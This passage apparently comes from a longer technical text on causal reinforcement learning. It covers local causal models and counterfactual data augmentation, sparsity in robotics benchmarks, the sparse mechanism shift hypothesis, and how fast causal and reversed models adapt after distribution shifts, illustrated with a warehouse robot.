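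A more common difficulty is that the parents of a variable change from moment to moment. Suppose a second robot works in the same aisle of eleven cells. Each robot moves at most one cell per step, so they can interfere with each other only if they are one or two cells apart, as they are in 19 of the 55 possible pairs of cells. In the other 36, neither robot affects the other's next location. But a factored MDP has one graph for all states, so it must include an arrow from each robot to the other.

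A causal graph needs an arrow from one variable to another if the first affects the second in even one situation, however unlikely. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) argue in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* that this makes the graph fully connected, or nearly so, in most practical cases. In billiards, for example, any ball can hit any other, so over a whole game every ball is a parent of every other ball, even though most of them are rolling freely or lying still at any given moment.

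Their solution is the local causal model, which restricts every mechanism to inputs from a chosen subset $\mathcal{L}$ of the state-action combinations and deletes each arrow that no longer makes a difference. If $\mathcal{L}$ consists of the situations in which the two robots are at least three cells apart, the graph splits into two separate pieces, one for each robot, although the underlying equations have not changed. Pitis and colleagues call these pieces "independent" mechanisms, meaning that no arrow joins them. This is a stronger condition than the ICM principle, under which one mechanism's output can be another's input.

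### Recombining recorded transitions

Local causal models let an agent make new training data from old. Suppose that in one recorded step, robot A moves from cell 2 to cell 3 while robot B waits at cell 9. In another, A waits at cell 1 while B moves from cell 7 to cell 6. The robots had no effect on each other in either step, so a step in which A moves from 2 to 3 while B moves from 7 to 6 is also possible, even if it never happened.

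Pitis and colleagues call this method counterfactual data augmentation, or CoDA. For two recorded transitions, the algorithm

1. works out which present variables affect which next variables in each transition,
2. finds a separate piece that both local graphs have in common,
3. copies that piece from one transition into the other, and
4. checks that the piece is still separate in the new combination, discarding the result if it is not.

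The check is needed because combining pieces from two safe situations can produce an unsafe one, for instance if the copied robot ends up next to the other. From $n$ transitions with $m$ separate pieces each, the method can produce up to $n^m$ combinations, so a thousand recorded steps of two robots can yield up to a million.

The pieces must also follow the same equations in both transitions. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. The floor does not change within either room, so movement appears not to depend on it. But a movement copied from the icy room into the other would be wrong.

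The researchers tested CoDA on three sets of tasks, including a simulated game of Pong and robot manipulation. In Pong, where the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded data, CoDA helped about as much as doubling the real data. With 25,000 recorded steps, the agent's mean success was 13.2 on real data alone and 43.8 with an equal amount of recombined data added. With 250,000 steps, the best mixture of real and recombined data raised it from 78.2 to 87.8. In two tasks where a robot pushed or slid objects, the agent needed about half as much experience with CoDA. For these two tasks, the researchers used the rule that objects more than 10 centimetres apart do not interact, instead of learning the local graphs.

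In the remaining task, four objects bounced around a two-dimensional box. Pitis and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next state, then used it both to generate imaginary experience and to identify which objects were interacting, for use in CoDA. The imaginary experience was poor, but the agent trained with CoDA learned faster than the baseline. A model can therefore show how an environment divides even when its predictions are too inaccurate to train on.

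These experiments show that such tasks have local structure and that using it reduces the data needed. They do not test adaptation to a shift, because the mechanisms stayed the same throughout. CoDA also generates only steps in which the pieces do not interact, so an agent trained on too many of them encounters too few collisions.

### How sparse are standard benchmarks?

Pitis and colleagues chose tasks with separate objects. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) asked whether widely used robotics benchmarks have a similar structure. They measured this in eight simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, as implemented in MuJoCo Playground. The tasks include balancing a pole on a cart, catching a ball on a string in a cup, spinning an object with a finger, swimming, and running with a two-legged or cheetah-like body.

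For each task they trained an agent and recorded a million steps of its behaviour, with some randomness in its actions. At every step they computed the Jacobian of the simulator's equations, a table of derivatives that show how much each variable at the next step would change if one current variable or action changed very slightly. If there is no arrow between two variables, the entry is zero in every state. A zero in a single state doesn't prove that there is no arrow, since the variable may have an effect in other states.

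Very few entries were always zero. In four of the tasks there were none:

| Task | State variables | Entries that were always zero |
|---|---|---|
| BallInCup | 8 | 0 of 64 |
| CartpoleBalance | 4 | 0 of 16 |
| FingerSpin | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| FingerTurnEasy | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| CheetahRun | 18 | 17 of 324 (5%) |
| WalkerRun | 18 | 17 of 324 (5%) |
| SwimmerSwimmer6 | 16 | 30 of 256 (12%) |
| ReacherHard | 4 | 3 of 16 (19%) |

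The table covers the effects of state variables on one another. The effects of actions had no permanent zeros in any task, so every action affected every variable at some point.

However, many entries were zero for part of the time, and when this happened depended largely on contact. Few variables affected one another when the finger was not touching the object, but many did when it pushed the object. In the ball-and-cup task, the graph was sparse while the string was slack and dense when the string was taut or the ball was in the cup. In the running tasks, the graph varied with the gait. The share of zeros took only a few values in each task, and it typically stayed the same for several steps before changing abruptly.

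Pandaram and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks to predict the next state. The networks' Jacobians had several orders of magnitude fewer zeros than the simulator's, even when training penalised deviations from the true derivatives. A general penalty on large derivatives produced more zeros but made the predictions worse.

The study is strong evidence against assuming one sparse graph for tasks like these, but its data came from trained agents, which visit only some of the possible states. Most of the tasks also involve a single jointed body, in which moving one part affects the rest, so the results could be quite different for a room full of separate objects. The researchers counted an entry as zero only below $10^{-12}$, so even a minute influence counted as an arrow. Lu and colleagues' approximation would drop such influences and accept a small error.

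Partial relearning is also possible with a dense graph. In the parameter count above, making every variable a parent of every other still left the charge mechanism as one of four, but increased its parameters from 4,500 to 450,000. Abrupt changes in the graph cause a different problem, because an agent that assumes a fixed graph could mistake its first contact with an object for a change in the mechanism. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, instead makes the local graph depend on the action, and represents whether an arrow exists separately from how strong it is.

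### The choice of variables

These results all depend on which variables describe the state. Lange and Kording write in *Causality in the human niche* (2025) that the world is "remarkably simple" when expressed in causally relevant variables. For most purposes, it is enough to say that a vase broke because the cat knocked it off the shelf, though a physicist could describe the stresses and cracks among its molecules. They add that the right causal model may depend on the agent's goals and perspective.

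A change of variables can destroy a division into mechanisms even if it loses no information. Suppose the warehouse robot stores the sum and difference of its location and charge instead of the two values themselves. It can still recover both values. But a worn battery, which would have changed only the rule for charge, now changes the rules for both the sum and the difference.

Pixels are a more realistic case. Rosenberg and Mansour cite images as a natural example of a factored MDP, because each pixel depends only on its neighbours. But dividing an environment into pixels can still be useless for relearning, even when this is true. For example, a camera might show the aisle as a strip of eleven pixels, with the robot as one bright pixel. A forward command moves the robot one cell with probability 0.9, and otherwise the wheels slip and it stays in place.

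If the variable is the robot's location, its movement is one mechanism with one parameter, the chance of slipping. If the variables are pixels, each pixel's next value depends only on its current value, the pixel behind it and the action, so the graph is sparse. But multiplying the pixel rules together gives the wrong distribution, because it treats the pixels' next values as independent. The new pixel becomes bright with probability 0.9 and the old one stays bright with probability 0.1, so the model predicts two robots 9 per cent of the time and no robot another 9 per cent. If worn tyres raise the chance of slipping to 0.5, the rules for all eleven pixels change together.

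The graph must therefore be sparse, and its variables must also be ones that the environment's changes affect separately. CoDA and the Dynamic Sparsity measurements start from variables that a simulator or a researcher supplied. Pandaram and colleagues left out camera images because an image does not generally determine the full state, so the derivatives of one image with respect to the previous one may not exist.

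World models that represent a scene as a set of objects are one attempt to get closer to suitable variables. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2025) presents an agent that divides each observation into object-like parts and predicts how they interact. On benchmarks with many objects, it learned from less data and performed better than leading agents. This supports objects as a useful unit for learning, but a part that tracks an object can still mix several mechanisms. For example, a single "robot" part would mix the battery, wheels and load.

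## When a distribution shift changes only a few mechanisms

Even with well-chosen variables, an agent has less to relearn only if the changes it meets affect few of the variables' mechanisms. In their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, Schölkopf and colleagues propose that small changes in a distribution tend to alter only a few factors of the causal factorisation and "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously".

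### How much the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis includes the words "tend to" and "usually", so a single shift that changes every mechanism does not refute it. To refute it, researchers would need a collection of small shifts, most of which changed every mechanism. They would first have to decide which variables to use, how large a difference counts as a change, and what makes a shift small, because the hypothesis specifies none of these. If "small" just means "changing few mechanisms", the hypothesis is true by definition.

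Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, formalize the hypothesis as saying that at least one mechanism changes but not all of them do, so a shift that changes 99 mechanisms out of 100 would qualify. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes instead that each mechanism differs in fewer than half of all pairs of environments, which would still allow 40 changes out of 100 in a typical pair. Partial relearning needs a stronger assumption than either, because an agent that must relearn 40 or 99 mechanisms out of 100 saves much less than one that must relearn two.

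With limited data, nobody can distinguish a very small change in a mechanism from no change. Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, met this problem when they looked for hidden causal variables in social surveys, treating countries as environments. They set the expected rate of change for each mechanism at only 10 per cent, but their model still tended to fit random differences between environments as many weak changes. They therefore refined the hypothesis so that only changes with non-negligible effects had to be sparse, and set a minimum size for a change, which made the results much more reliable.

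Their measure of size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It has a useful property here. If $P$ is the old distribution and $Q$ the new one, and both have the same causal graph, the divergence between them is the sum of the divergences of the mechanisms:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[D\bigl(P(X_i \mid \mathbf{PA}_i) \,\|\, Q(X_i \mid \mathbf{PA}_i)\bigr)\bigr].$$

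Garg and colleagues count a mechanism as changed only if its divergence is at least 0.1. A shift with a total divergence of 0.25 can therefore change at most two mechanisms. The warehouse robot has four mechanisms, so a shift must have a total divergence of at least 0.4 to change all of them. So if "small" means a small divergence, part of the hypothesis follows from arithmetic. The hypothesis is an empirical claim only for shifts large enough to have changed every mechanism by at least 0.1.

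### Kinds of shift in reinforcement learning

In *AdaRL*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) classify shifts by the part of the environment that changes. Their model has separate "change factors" for the dynamics of each state variable, the observation function and the reward. These factors are numbers that are constant within an environment but differ between environments. They tested the model on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on the video game Pong. The table adds two kinds of shift, a new starting state and a new policy, for which their model has no change factor.

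| What changes | In the warehouse | In Cartpole or Pong | Best action in a given true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics of a variable | The battery wears out | The cart becomes heavier | Can change |
| Observation function | Dust settles on the lens | The image has more noise or other colours | Stays the same |
| Reward | The manager cuts the reward for a delivery | Points depend on where the ball hits the paddle | Can change |
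| Starting state | The night shift parks the robot at the bench | The pole starts at a steeper angle | Stays the same |
| The agent's policy | The robot charges less often | The agent improves with practice | Stays the same |

Huang and colleagues prove that an agent can ignore some changes when it adapts its policy. A change in the dynamics matters only if it affects a variable that can influence later rewards. A change in the observation function never alters the best action in a given true state, although the agent may have to relearn how to recognise that state. The table entry applies when the agent can still recognise it. If the lens is too dusty for the robot to tell where it is, moving cautiously may be better.

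### Shifts that the agent causes

An agent can cause a large distribution shift even when its environment doesn't change. Suppose the robot used to charge fully before every trip. Each round trip uses 30 percentage points of charge, so its charge stayed between 70 and 100 per cent. It then learns to charge only when it has less than 40 per cent, so its charge now falls as low as 10 per cent. Most of the charge levels it meets are new, but the battery, the wheels, the crates and the floor behave as before.

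The causal factorisation describes this shift well. The probability of a sequence of states and actions is

$$P(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and only the policy $\pi$ has changed. In the causal graph used by Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, the policy is the mechanism that sets the action, so adopting a new policy is an intervention on that mechanism. The shift is as sparse as a shift can be, and the agent knows exactly what changed. Its world model may still fail, because it has little or no data on low charge levels.

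If the model lacks a variable, a new policy can also look like a change in the environment. Suppose the robot's model of its battery leaves out whether the robot is carrying a crate. Each move uses two points of charge with a crate and one without. If the robot carries a crate on half its moves, the model learns an average of 1.5 points per move. If a new policy has it carry a crate on 80 per cent of its moves, the average rises to 1.8, and the battery appears to have worn out even though it hasn't changed.

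### Reasons to expect sparse shifts

Schölkopf and colleagues call the hypothesis a consequence of the ICM principle in their introduction, but where they state it, they write only that it is "consistent with" the influence half of the principle. The weaker wording is right, because independence means that a worn battery doesn't alter the floor, but a flood can still damage everything in the warehouse.

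Even if mechanisms change independently of one another, many of them can change in the same shift. Suppose there are ten mechanisms and each has a 50 per cent chance of changing. All ten will change together only about once in a thousand shifts, so it is safe to claim that shifts usually do not affect every factor. But a shift will change five of them on average. For changes to be few, each mechanism must also be unlikely to change, and the ICM principle does not determine how likely each one is to change.

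Seitzer and colleagues offer a physical reason why a shift may change only a few mechanisms. Agents and physical processes have a "limited interventional range", meaning that they act on what is near them, and only some of the time. For example, a technician repairs one robot, and a leak wets one part of the floor. Lange and Kording add that people prefer simple causal explanations and build their surroundings to match, as with a light switch designed to change one thing.

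Seitzer and colleagues tested a related idea, that a robot's actions affect an object only in some situations. They trained a neural network to predict where an object would be after each possible action of a simulated robot arm. If the predictions are the same for every action, the arm has no influence on the object at that moment. Formally, their measure is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the object's next state $S'_j$, given the current state:

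$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S = s).$$

In a pick-and-place task, the measure ranked a situation where the agent had influence above one where it had none 97 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Rewarding the agent for reaching situations where it had influence let it achieve a 60 per cent success rate four times faster.

These results support the idea of limited reach, but they concern influence on an object's position in an environment whose rules stay fixed. An arm that pushes a box moves it without changing the rules of its motion. For shifts to be sparse, the processes that change the rules must also have limited reach. Wear and local repairs have limited reach, but cold weather and a software update sent to every robot do not.

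### Hard cases

When a shift seems to change many mechanisms, choosing different variables can often make it sparse. One trivial choice always works, which is to add a variable called "environment" that causes everything else, so that every shift is a change in that one variable. The hypothesis that shifts are sparse can then never be wrong, but it doesn't help an agent, which still has to learn how everything behaves under each new value of "environment". A new variable is more than a label if someone can measure or set it separately and if adding it leads to predictions that could turn out false.

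When the robot is modeled with four variables, a worn battery changes one of its four mechanisms. If an engineer instead models each of the battery's 20 cells separately, the robot has 23 mechanisms, and wear changes 20 of them. Treating the battery as one unit makes the shift sparse again, but this works only if the total charge predicts how the robot behaves, which is an empirical claim about batteries.

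Frost makes the battery drain faster and the floor slippery, so two mechanisms change together. If temperature is added as a variable that affects both, only the distribution of temperature has changed. This can be tested, because warming the battery should then restore its range but not the grip. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* treats variables whose mechanisms often change together as a sign of such a hidden influence. If the battery and grip mechanisms each changed independently in 20 per cent of pairs of environments, both would change in only 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 20 per cent if cold weather caused every change.

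Even with the new variable, the robot still needs data. A robot that has only worked in warm buildings has no data on how its battery behaves at −10°C. The rule that links temperature to drain has not changed, but the robot never learned the part that covers low temperatures.

Changing gravity in Cartpole alters the rules for two of the four state variables, the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity, because gravity acts on the pole and the pole's motion pushes the cart. If gravity is represented as a single number, the change is sparse because it alters only that number. This claim is testable because an agent that has inferred the number from the pole's motion can use it to predict the cart's motion.

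The agent can learn how each rule depends on gravity only if gravity varies during training, as it did for Huang and colleagues. They gave their agent 50 samples from a new environment and compared its score with that of an agent trained entirely there. It reached 89 per cent of that score when the new gravity was within the training range, and 73 per cent when it was outside. When the cart's mass changed as well, with both values within their training ranges, it reached 72 per cent. Scores varied widely between runs, so the exact differences mean little.

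**A moved camera.** If the camera slips so that everything appears one cell further left, only the observation function changes, provided the variables are true positions. If they are positions in the image, the rules for charging, loading and delivery are all wrong, because each now happens one cell further left in the image. Huang and colleagues class a rotated Pong screen as a change in the dynamics, which makes sense if the variables are screen positions, but with true positions it would be a change in the observation function.

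Describing the scene by true positions is more than a relabelling, because it implies that when the camera slips, every object in the image moves by the same amount and the charge meter is unaffected. A learner's assumptions can also rule out the right answer in advance. Garg and colleagues assume that the link between hidden variables and measurements is the same everywhere, so their method would have to attribute the effects of a slipped camera to a change in the hidden variables.

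When agents adapt to each other, changing one agent's policy can change another's, which violates the ICM principle. Suppose a second robot has learned to wait because the first never gives way. If the first robot starts giving way, the second eventually stops waiting. The shift is sparse again if we treat the second robot's memory of past encounters as a variable and its learning rule as the mechanism, because the learning rule hasn't changed.

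The hypothesis is closest to being untestable here, because almost any behaviour is compatible with "it learns from experience". A more specific rule, such as "it stops waiting after the other robot has given way three times", can be tested and found wrong. The second robot's policy also keeps changing while the first is working. *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that AdaRL's change factors are constant within an environment, so they do not suit this kind of change.

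A distribution shift can introduce a new kind of object. If someone brings a trolley into the warehouse, the model has no variable for it and no mechanism for how it moves. The trolley can also block the aisle, so it becomes a new cause of the robot's location. Perry and colleagues assume the same variables and causal graph in every environment, so their version of the hypothesis does not cover this case.

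Rules for types of object can help the robot predict how the trolley will behave. If the model has one rule for how solid objects behave when pushed, with mass and friction as variables, the robot only needs the trolley's values for these. The prediction fails if the trolley has a motor, and then the robot has to learn a new mechanism. Lange and Kording describe a person in an unfamiliar room who guesses that a push button works the lights because it resembles a switch. They note that such inference conflicts with the information half of the ICM principle.

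Perry and colleagues suggest that whether shifts are sparse depends on the level of description. In their view, the microscopic laws of physics never change, while a model with very few variables omits so many causes that every mechanism in it may change. They expect sparse shifts at levels somewhere in between.

### Using sparse shifts to find causal direction

As with the weather stations, a shift that is sparse in the causal factorisation is usually not sparse in an entangled one. Suppose a crude meter reports the battery's drain only as high or low, and the robot carries a crate half the time. With invented numbers, a worn battery has these effects:

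| | Sound battery | Worn battery |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal factorisation** | | |
| P(crate) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(high drain, given a crate) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| P(high drain, given no crate) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Entangled factorisation** | | |
| P(high drain) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| P(crate, given high drain) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| P(crate, given low drain) | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The wear changes only one of the two causal factors, the rule for drain, but it changes both entangled factors. Perry and colleagues prove that with two variables, a change to either mechanism changes both entangled factors unless the numbers happen to cancel out. They would cancel out, for example, if wear raised 0.80 to 0.90 and lowered 0.20 to 0.10, because the overall chance of high drain would stay at 0.50.

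With more variables, a factor in a wrong graph can change even if the variable's true mechanism has not. The factor may leave out a cause whose distribution has changed, or it may treat an effect as a cause and so change when that effect's mechanism changes. Other factors can stay the same, which is why Schölkopf and colleagues write that "many, if not all" factors will change.

Perry and colleagues used this asymmetry to find causal direction with a method called the Mechanism Shift Score. The method starts from the graphs that fit the data equally well within a single environment. For each graph, it compares every pair of environments and counts the variables whose distribution, given their supposed causes, differs between the two. It chooses the graph with the lowest count, because the true graph never has a higher count than any other.

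Comparing environments in pairs is important because fewer mechanisms may differ between two environments than across the whole set. Suppose four warehouses each differ from a standard one in one mechanism, which is the battery in the first, the wheels in the second, the crates in the third and the floor in the fourth. Any two of these four differ in only two mechanisms, but all four mechanisms vary in the pooled data. In simulations with perfect statistical tests, the pairwise method found the whole causal graph once there were enough environments. An established method that pooled the data could not find more causal directions than it could from a single environment.

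Perry and colleagues also give a lower limit on the probability of success. If every mechanism has the same probability $\rho$ of differing between two environments, independently of the others, the probability that the true graph is the only one with the lowest score is at least

$$1 - m\bigl(1 - \rho(1 - \rho)\bigr)^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor},$$

where $m$ is the number of candidate graphs and $n$ the number of environments. For two variables and two candidate graphs, this guarantees 95 per cent with 26 environments if $\rho$ is 0.5. It takes 80 environments if $\rho$ is 0.1, and also 80 if it is 0.9. The method therefore needs some mechanisms to change and others to stay the same, but not for changes to be rare. Its success is not evidence that an agent would have little to relearn.

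In one simulation, the method even found the right direction after both mechanisms had changed, because the statistical tests were too weak to detect one of the changes. Perry and colleagues conclude that the method can be useful when many mechanisms change, as long as only a few of the changes are large enough to detect. They stress that sparsity is hard to verify and that the hypothesis is "not a fact".

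Perry and colleagues applied their method to real data once, using measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine experimental conditions. Given a published network with its arrowheads removed, the method recovered most of the published directions, and other researchers also dispute the ones it missed. But in the best graph, an average of about 8.9 of the 11 mechanisms differed between two conditions. Perry and colleagues call this relatively high, though it satisfies their definition of sparse. They add that violations of their assumptions may have inflated the count. The conditions were also deliberate disturbances of the cells, which may not be small shifts. If the count is accurate, a learner that moved from one condition to another could keep only about two of its 11 mechanisms on average.

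## Whether relearning only the changed mechanisms is faster

After a sparse shift, most of an agent's mechanisms are still right and a few are wrong. The agent saves data only if it can correct the wrong ones with fewer examples than relearning everything would take and the others still predict correctly on the inputs they now receive. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, studied how quickly wrong mechanisms can be corrected in the smallest causal system, a cause $X$ and an effect $Y$ with $N$ possible values each.

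They compared a causal model, which has one module for $P(X)$ and another for $P(Y \mid X)$, with a reversed model, which has modules for $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$. Each module is a table with its own parameters. After training on plenty of data from one distribution, the two models are equally good, as the two factorisations of the weather data were.

The researchers then replaced $P(X)$ with a new random distribution and kept $P(Y \mid X)$ the same. Both models adapted by gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter slightly to make the latest example more probable. Neither model had information about what had changed, and both could adjust all their parameters.

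### Why correct modules stay where they are

Bengio and colleagues prove that the expected gradient is zero for any module that has the right parents, that training has fitted perfectly, and whose true mechanism did not change. Under these conditions, examples arrive with exactly the probabilities that the module predicts. For any value $x$ of the cause, the expected gradient is therefore

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\, 1 = 0.$$

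Because this holds for each $x$ separately, it makes no difference that the values of $x$ now occur in new proportions.

For example, the warehouse robot's drain module might predict high drain with probability 0.8 when a crate is aboard. Each observation of high drain pushes the prediction up with a force of 0.2, and each observation of low drain pushes it down with a force of 0.8. With a crate aboard, high drain occurs four times as often as low drain, so the pushes cancel. If the robot starts carrying a crate on 80 per cent of its trips instead of half, the pushes come more often but still cancel. The same change raises the true probability of a crate given high drain from 0.80 to 0.94, so the pushes in the reversed model don't cancel until it has learned the new probability.

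A learner with the right modules therefore does not have to freeze the ones that are still correct, or even identify them. But the updates to those modules cancel only on average, so each example still moves their parameters a little. A learning rate high enough to fix the changed module quickly also makes these parameters fluctuate.

Bengio and colleagues expected the causal model to adapt faster because it has fewer parameters to re-estimate, and the amount of data a model needs tends to grow roughly in proportion to that number. A distribution over $N$ values has $N - 1$ free parameters, so the causal model has to re-estimate only $N - 1$ parameters. The reversed model has to re-estimate $P(Y)$ and all $N$ rows of $P(X \mid Y)$, which makes $N^2 - 1$. With $N = 10$, that is 9 parameters for the causal model and 99 for the reversed one.

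The model with the right modules adapted faster. The experiment used 100 training distributions and 100 changed versions of each, for 10,000 runs with $N = 10$. After every new example, each model was scored by the probability it assigned to a large test set from the new distribution. The gap between the models was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and eventually both reached the same level. An agent that can collect thousands of examples in its new conditions would therefore gain little from having the right modules.

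All of these experiments changed only the distribution of the cause, $P(X)$. Bengio and colleagues note that the advantage would be smaller if $P(Y \mid X)$ changed instead. With $N = 10$, the causal model would then have 90 parameters to re-estimate, compared with 99 for the reversed model.

### Distance instead of parameter count

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found a gap in the counting argument. Guarantees for gradient descent typically don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. For tables like these, the expected error after $T$ examples is at most

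$$\frac{\lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert^2 / c + cB^2}{2\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ is the nearest set of parameters that fits the new distribution, $c$ sets the learning rate and $B$ limits the size of a single gradient. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and a model whose parameters are averaged over all the steps.

The bound holds because, apart from noise, each step reduces the squared distance to $\theta^*$ by an amount at least proportional to the current error. The distance can't fall below zero, so the errors summed over all steps can't be much more than the initial squared distance. Since $B$ is the same for both models, Le Priol and colleagues compare them by that initial distance alone. So correcting a hundred parameters that each have to move slightly may be faster than correcting one that has to move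 a long way.

**A change to the cause.** The parameters are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant for each row, and Bayes' rule in logarithms is a sum:

$$\log P(x \mid y) = \log P(x) + \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y).$$

If only $P(x)$ changes, the first term changes by the same amount in every row of the reversed table, and the last term is constant within a row, so it doesn't affect the parameters. Each of the $N$ rows must therefore move exactly as far as the causal model's single table for $P(X)$. The reversed model must also correct $P(Y)$, so its squared distance is at least $N$ times that of the causal model.

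Because the robot's variables each take two values, log-odds can serve as the parameters. When the share of trips with a crate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its log-odds rise by 1.39, a squared distance of 1.92. In the reversed model, the log-odds of a crate rise by 1.39 both when drain is high and when it is low, and the overall chance of high drain rises from 0.50 to 0.68. The total squared distance is then 4.41, which is 2.3 times as large.

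To model a change to the effect, Le Priol and colleagues make $Y$ independent of $X$ and give it a new distribution. For example, a faulty meter might show high drain 90 per cent of the time, whether or not a crate is aboard. Both models then have to unlearn the dependence between $X$ and $Y$. That part of the distance is the same for both, because the term that links the two variables is the same in $\log P(y \mid x)$ and $\log P(x \mid y)$.

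The rest of the distance differs. The causal model has to move the average of its $N$ rows to the new distribution of $Y$, and it pays for this move $N$ times, once in each row. The reversed model has the new distribution in a single table, so it pays only once. It also has to bring the average of its own rows back to $P(X)$, but the cost of doing so does not depend on what happened to $Y$. Subtracting one squared distance from the other gives

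$$\delta_{\text{causal}} - \delta_{\text{reversed}} = (N-1)\bigl(\lVert s^* - q \rVert^2 - R^2\bigr),$$

where $s^*$ contains the parameters of the new distribution of $Y$, and the point $q$ and radius $R$ depend only on the old distributions. The causal model has less far to go only if $s^*$ lies within a distance $R$ of $q$. For the faulty meter, if half of the trips have a crate and drain was previously high with probability 0.8 with a crate and 0.2 without, the squared distance is 13.5 for the causal model and 8.7 for the reversed one.

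### The worn battery again

A worn battery does not cut drain off from load, so that formula does not apply to it. But it is easy to calculate the distances directly from the numbers used earlier to show that wear changes one causal factor and two entangled ones:

| | Sound battery | Worn battery | Squared change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal model** | | | |
| P(crate) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
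| P(high drain, given a crate) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| P(high drain, given no crate) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Total | | | 1.62 |
| **Reversed model** | | | |
| P(high drain) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| P(crate, given high drain) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| P(crate, given low drain) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | 0.88 |

The causal model has two parameters to correct and the reversed model has three, but the reversed model starts at only about half the squared distance from its correct parameters. A shift can therefore be sparse in the causal factorisation without the causal model starting closer to its correct parameters.

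Le Priol and colleagues also examined a narrower change, to a single row of $P(Y \mid X)$. The causal model had no significant advantage in their experiments. The two models' squared distances are on the same scale, even though with 20 values the change affects 20 parameters in the causal model and 420 in the reversed one. These counts include one redundant parameter per table row.

### Experiments with 20 values

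The researchers tested their theory with $N = 20$ and two priors for generating random distributions. The "dense" prior made every possible distribution equally likely for each row of $P(Y \mid X)$, while the "sparse" prior gave most rows nearly all their probability on a few values. They drew 100 starting distributions from each prior, changed the cause or the effect, and tuned each model's learning rate to perform best after 100 examples.

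| What changed | Dense prior | Sparse prior |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | Causal model much faster | Causal model slightly faster |
| The effect | Reversed model faster | No consistent difference |
| Average of five changes to each | Causal model faster | No consistent difference |

The starting distance predicted the error after 100 steps well, which supports using the bound as a measure of speed. Under the dense prior, the causal model did better on average because its advantage after changes to the cause was larger than its disadvantage after changes to the effect. Under the sparse prior, changes to the effect produced starting errors about ten times as large as changes to the cause did, and these errors outweighed the causal model's small advantage.

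The result for the dense prior, which Bengio and colleagues had also used, is less general than it looks. Averaging many random rows makes the effect's distribution almost uniform, while the cause's stays uneven. Le Priol and colleagues report that this difference alone identifies the cause with an error rate of about 0.001 when each variable has ten values. The sparse prior removes the difference by treating the two variables symmetrically, and under it the causal direction has no advantage on average over both kinds of change.

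The pattern extends from tables to normally distributed variables of ten dimensions, where the causal model was slightly faster after a change to the cause and the two models were equally fast after a change to the effect. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds a third variable that influences both the cause and the effect. A change to this variable puts both models at the same distance. A change to the cause again favours the causal model, by at least a factor of $N$, while a change to the effect favours it only under certain conditions.

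### What survives

The true causal model does not always adapt fastest, contrary to the conjecture. It does adapt faster after a change to the cause, and the proof that correct modules have zero expected gradient remains valid.

Partial relearning has a proven advantage when the distribution of the causes of battery drain changes but the drain rule stays the same, as when the warehouse starts to handle more crates or the robot adopts a new policy. A worn battery or tyre changes the rule itself. The theory gives no general guarantee for such shifts, even though they are the main reason to want partial relearning.

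However, the reversed model is an odd comparison for a reinforcement learning agent. The robot's present load comes before its next charge reading, so there is no reason to model them in reverse. A more realistic comparison is a single network that uses the same weights to predict both the battery and the wheels. When the battery wears out, training that network on new data can also disturb its predictions about the wheels. The two-variable experiments provide little evidence about this because their models keep separate tables, except for one table of all pairs that Le Priol and colleagues included for reference.

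Distance is also important only for learners that start from their old parameters and change them gradually. If a learner instead discards the changed tables and re-estimates them from counts, the expected error is roughly $d/2n$, where $d$ is the number of free parameters in those tables and $n$ is the number of new examples. The parameter count then matters: with 1,000 examples, the error is 0.0045 for 9 parameters and 0.05 for 99. For the robot with four mechanisms of 4,500 parameters each, re-estimating only the charge mechanism would take about a quarter of the data needed to re-estimate all four with the same total error, but the robot has to know which table to discard.

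Other learners also benefit directly from sparse changes. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) shows that in linear causal models, if only a few of the causal connections among the predictors change, only a few of the regression coefficients change. A method that looks for a small set of changed coefficients can then use its data mainly to estimate those.

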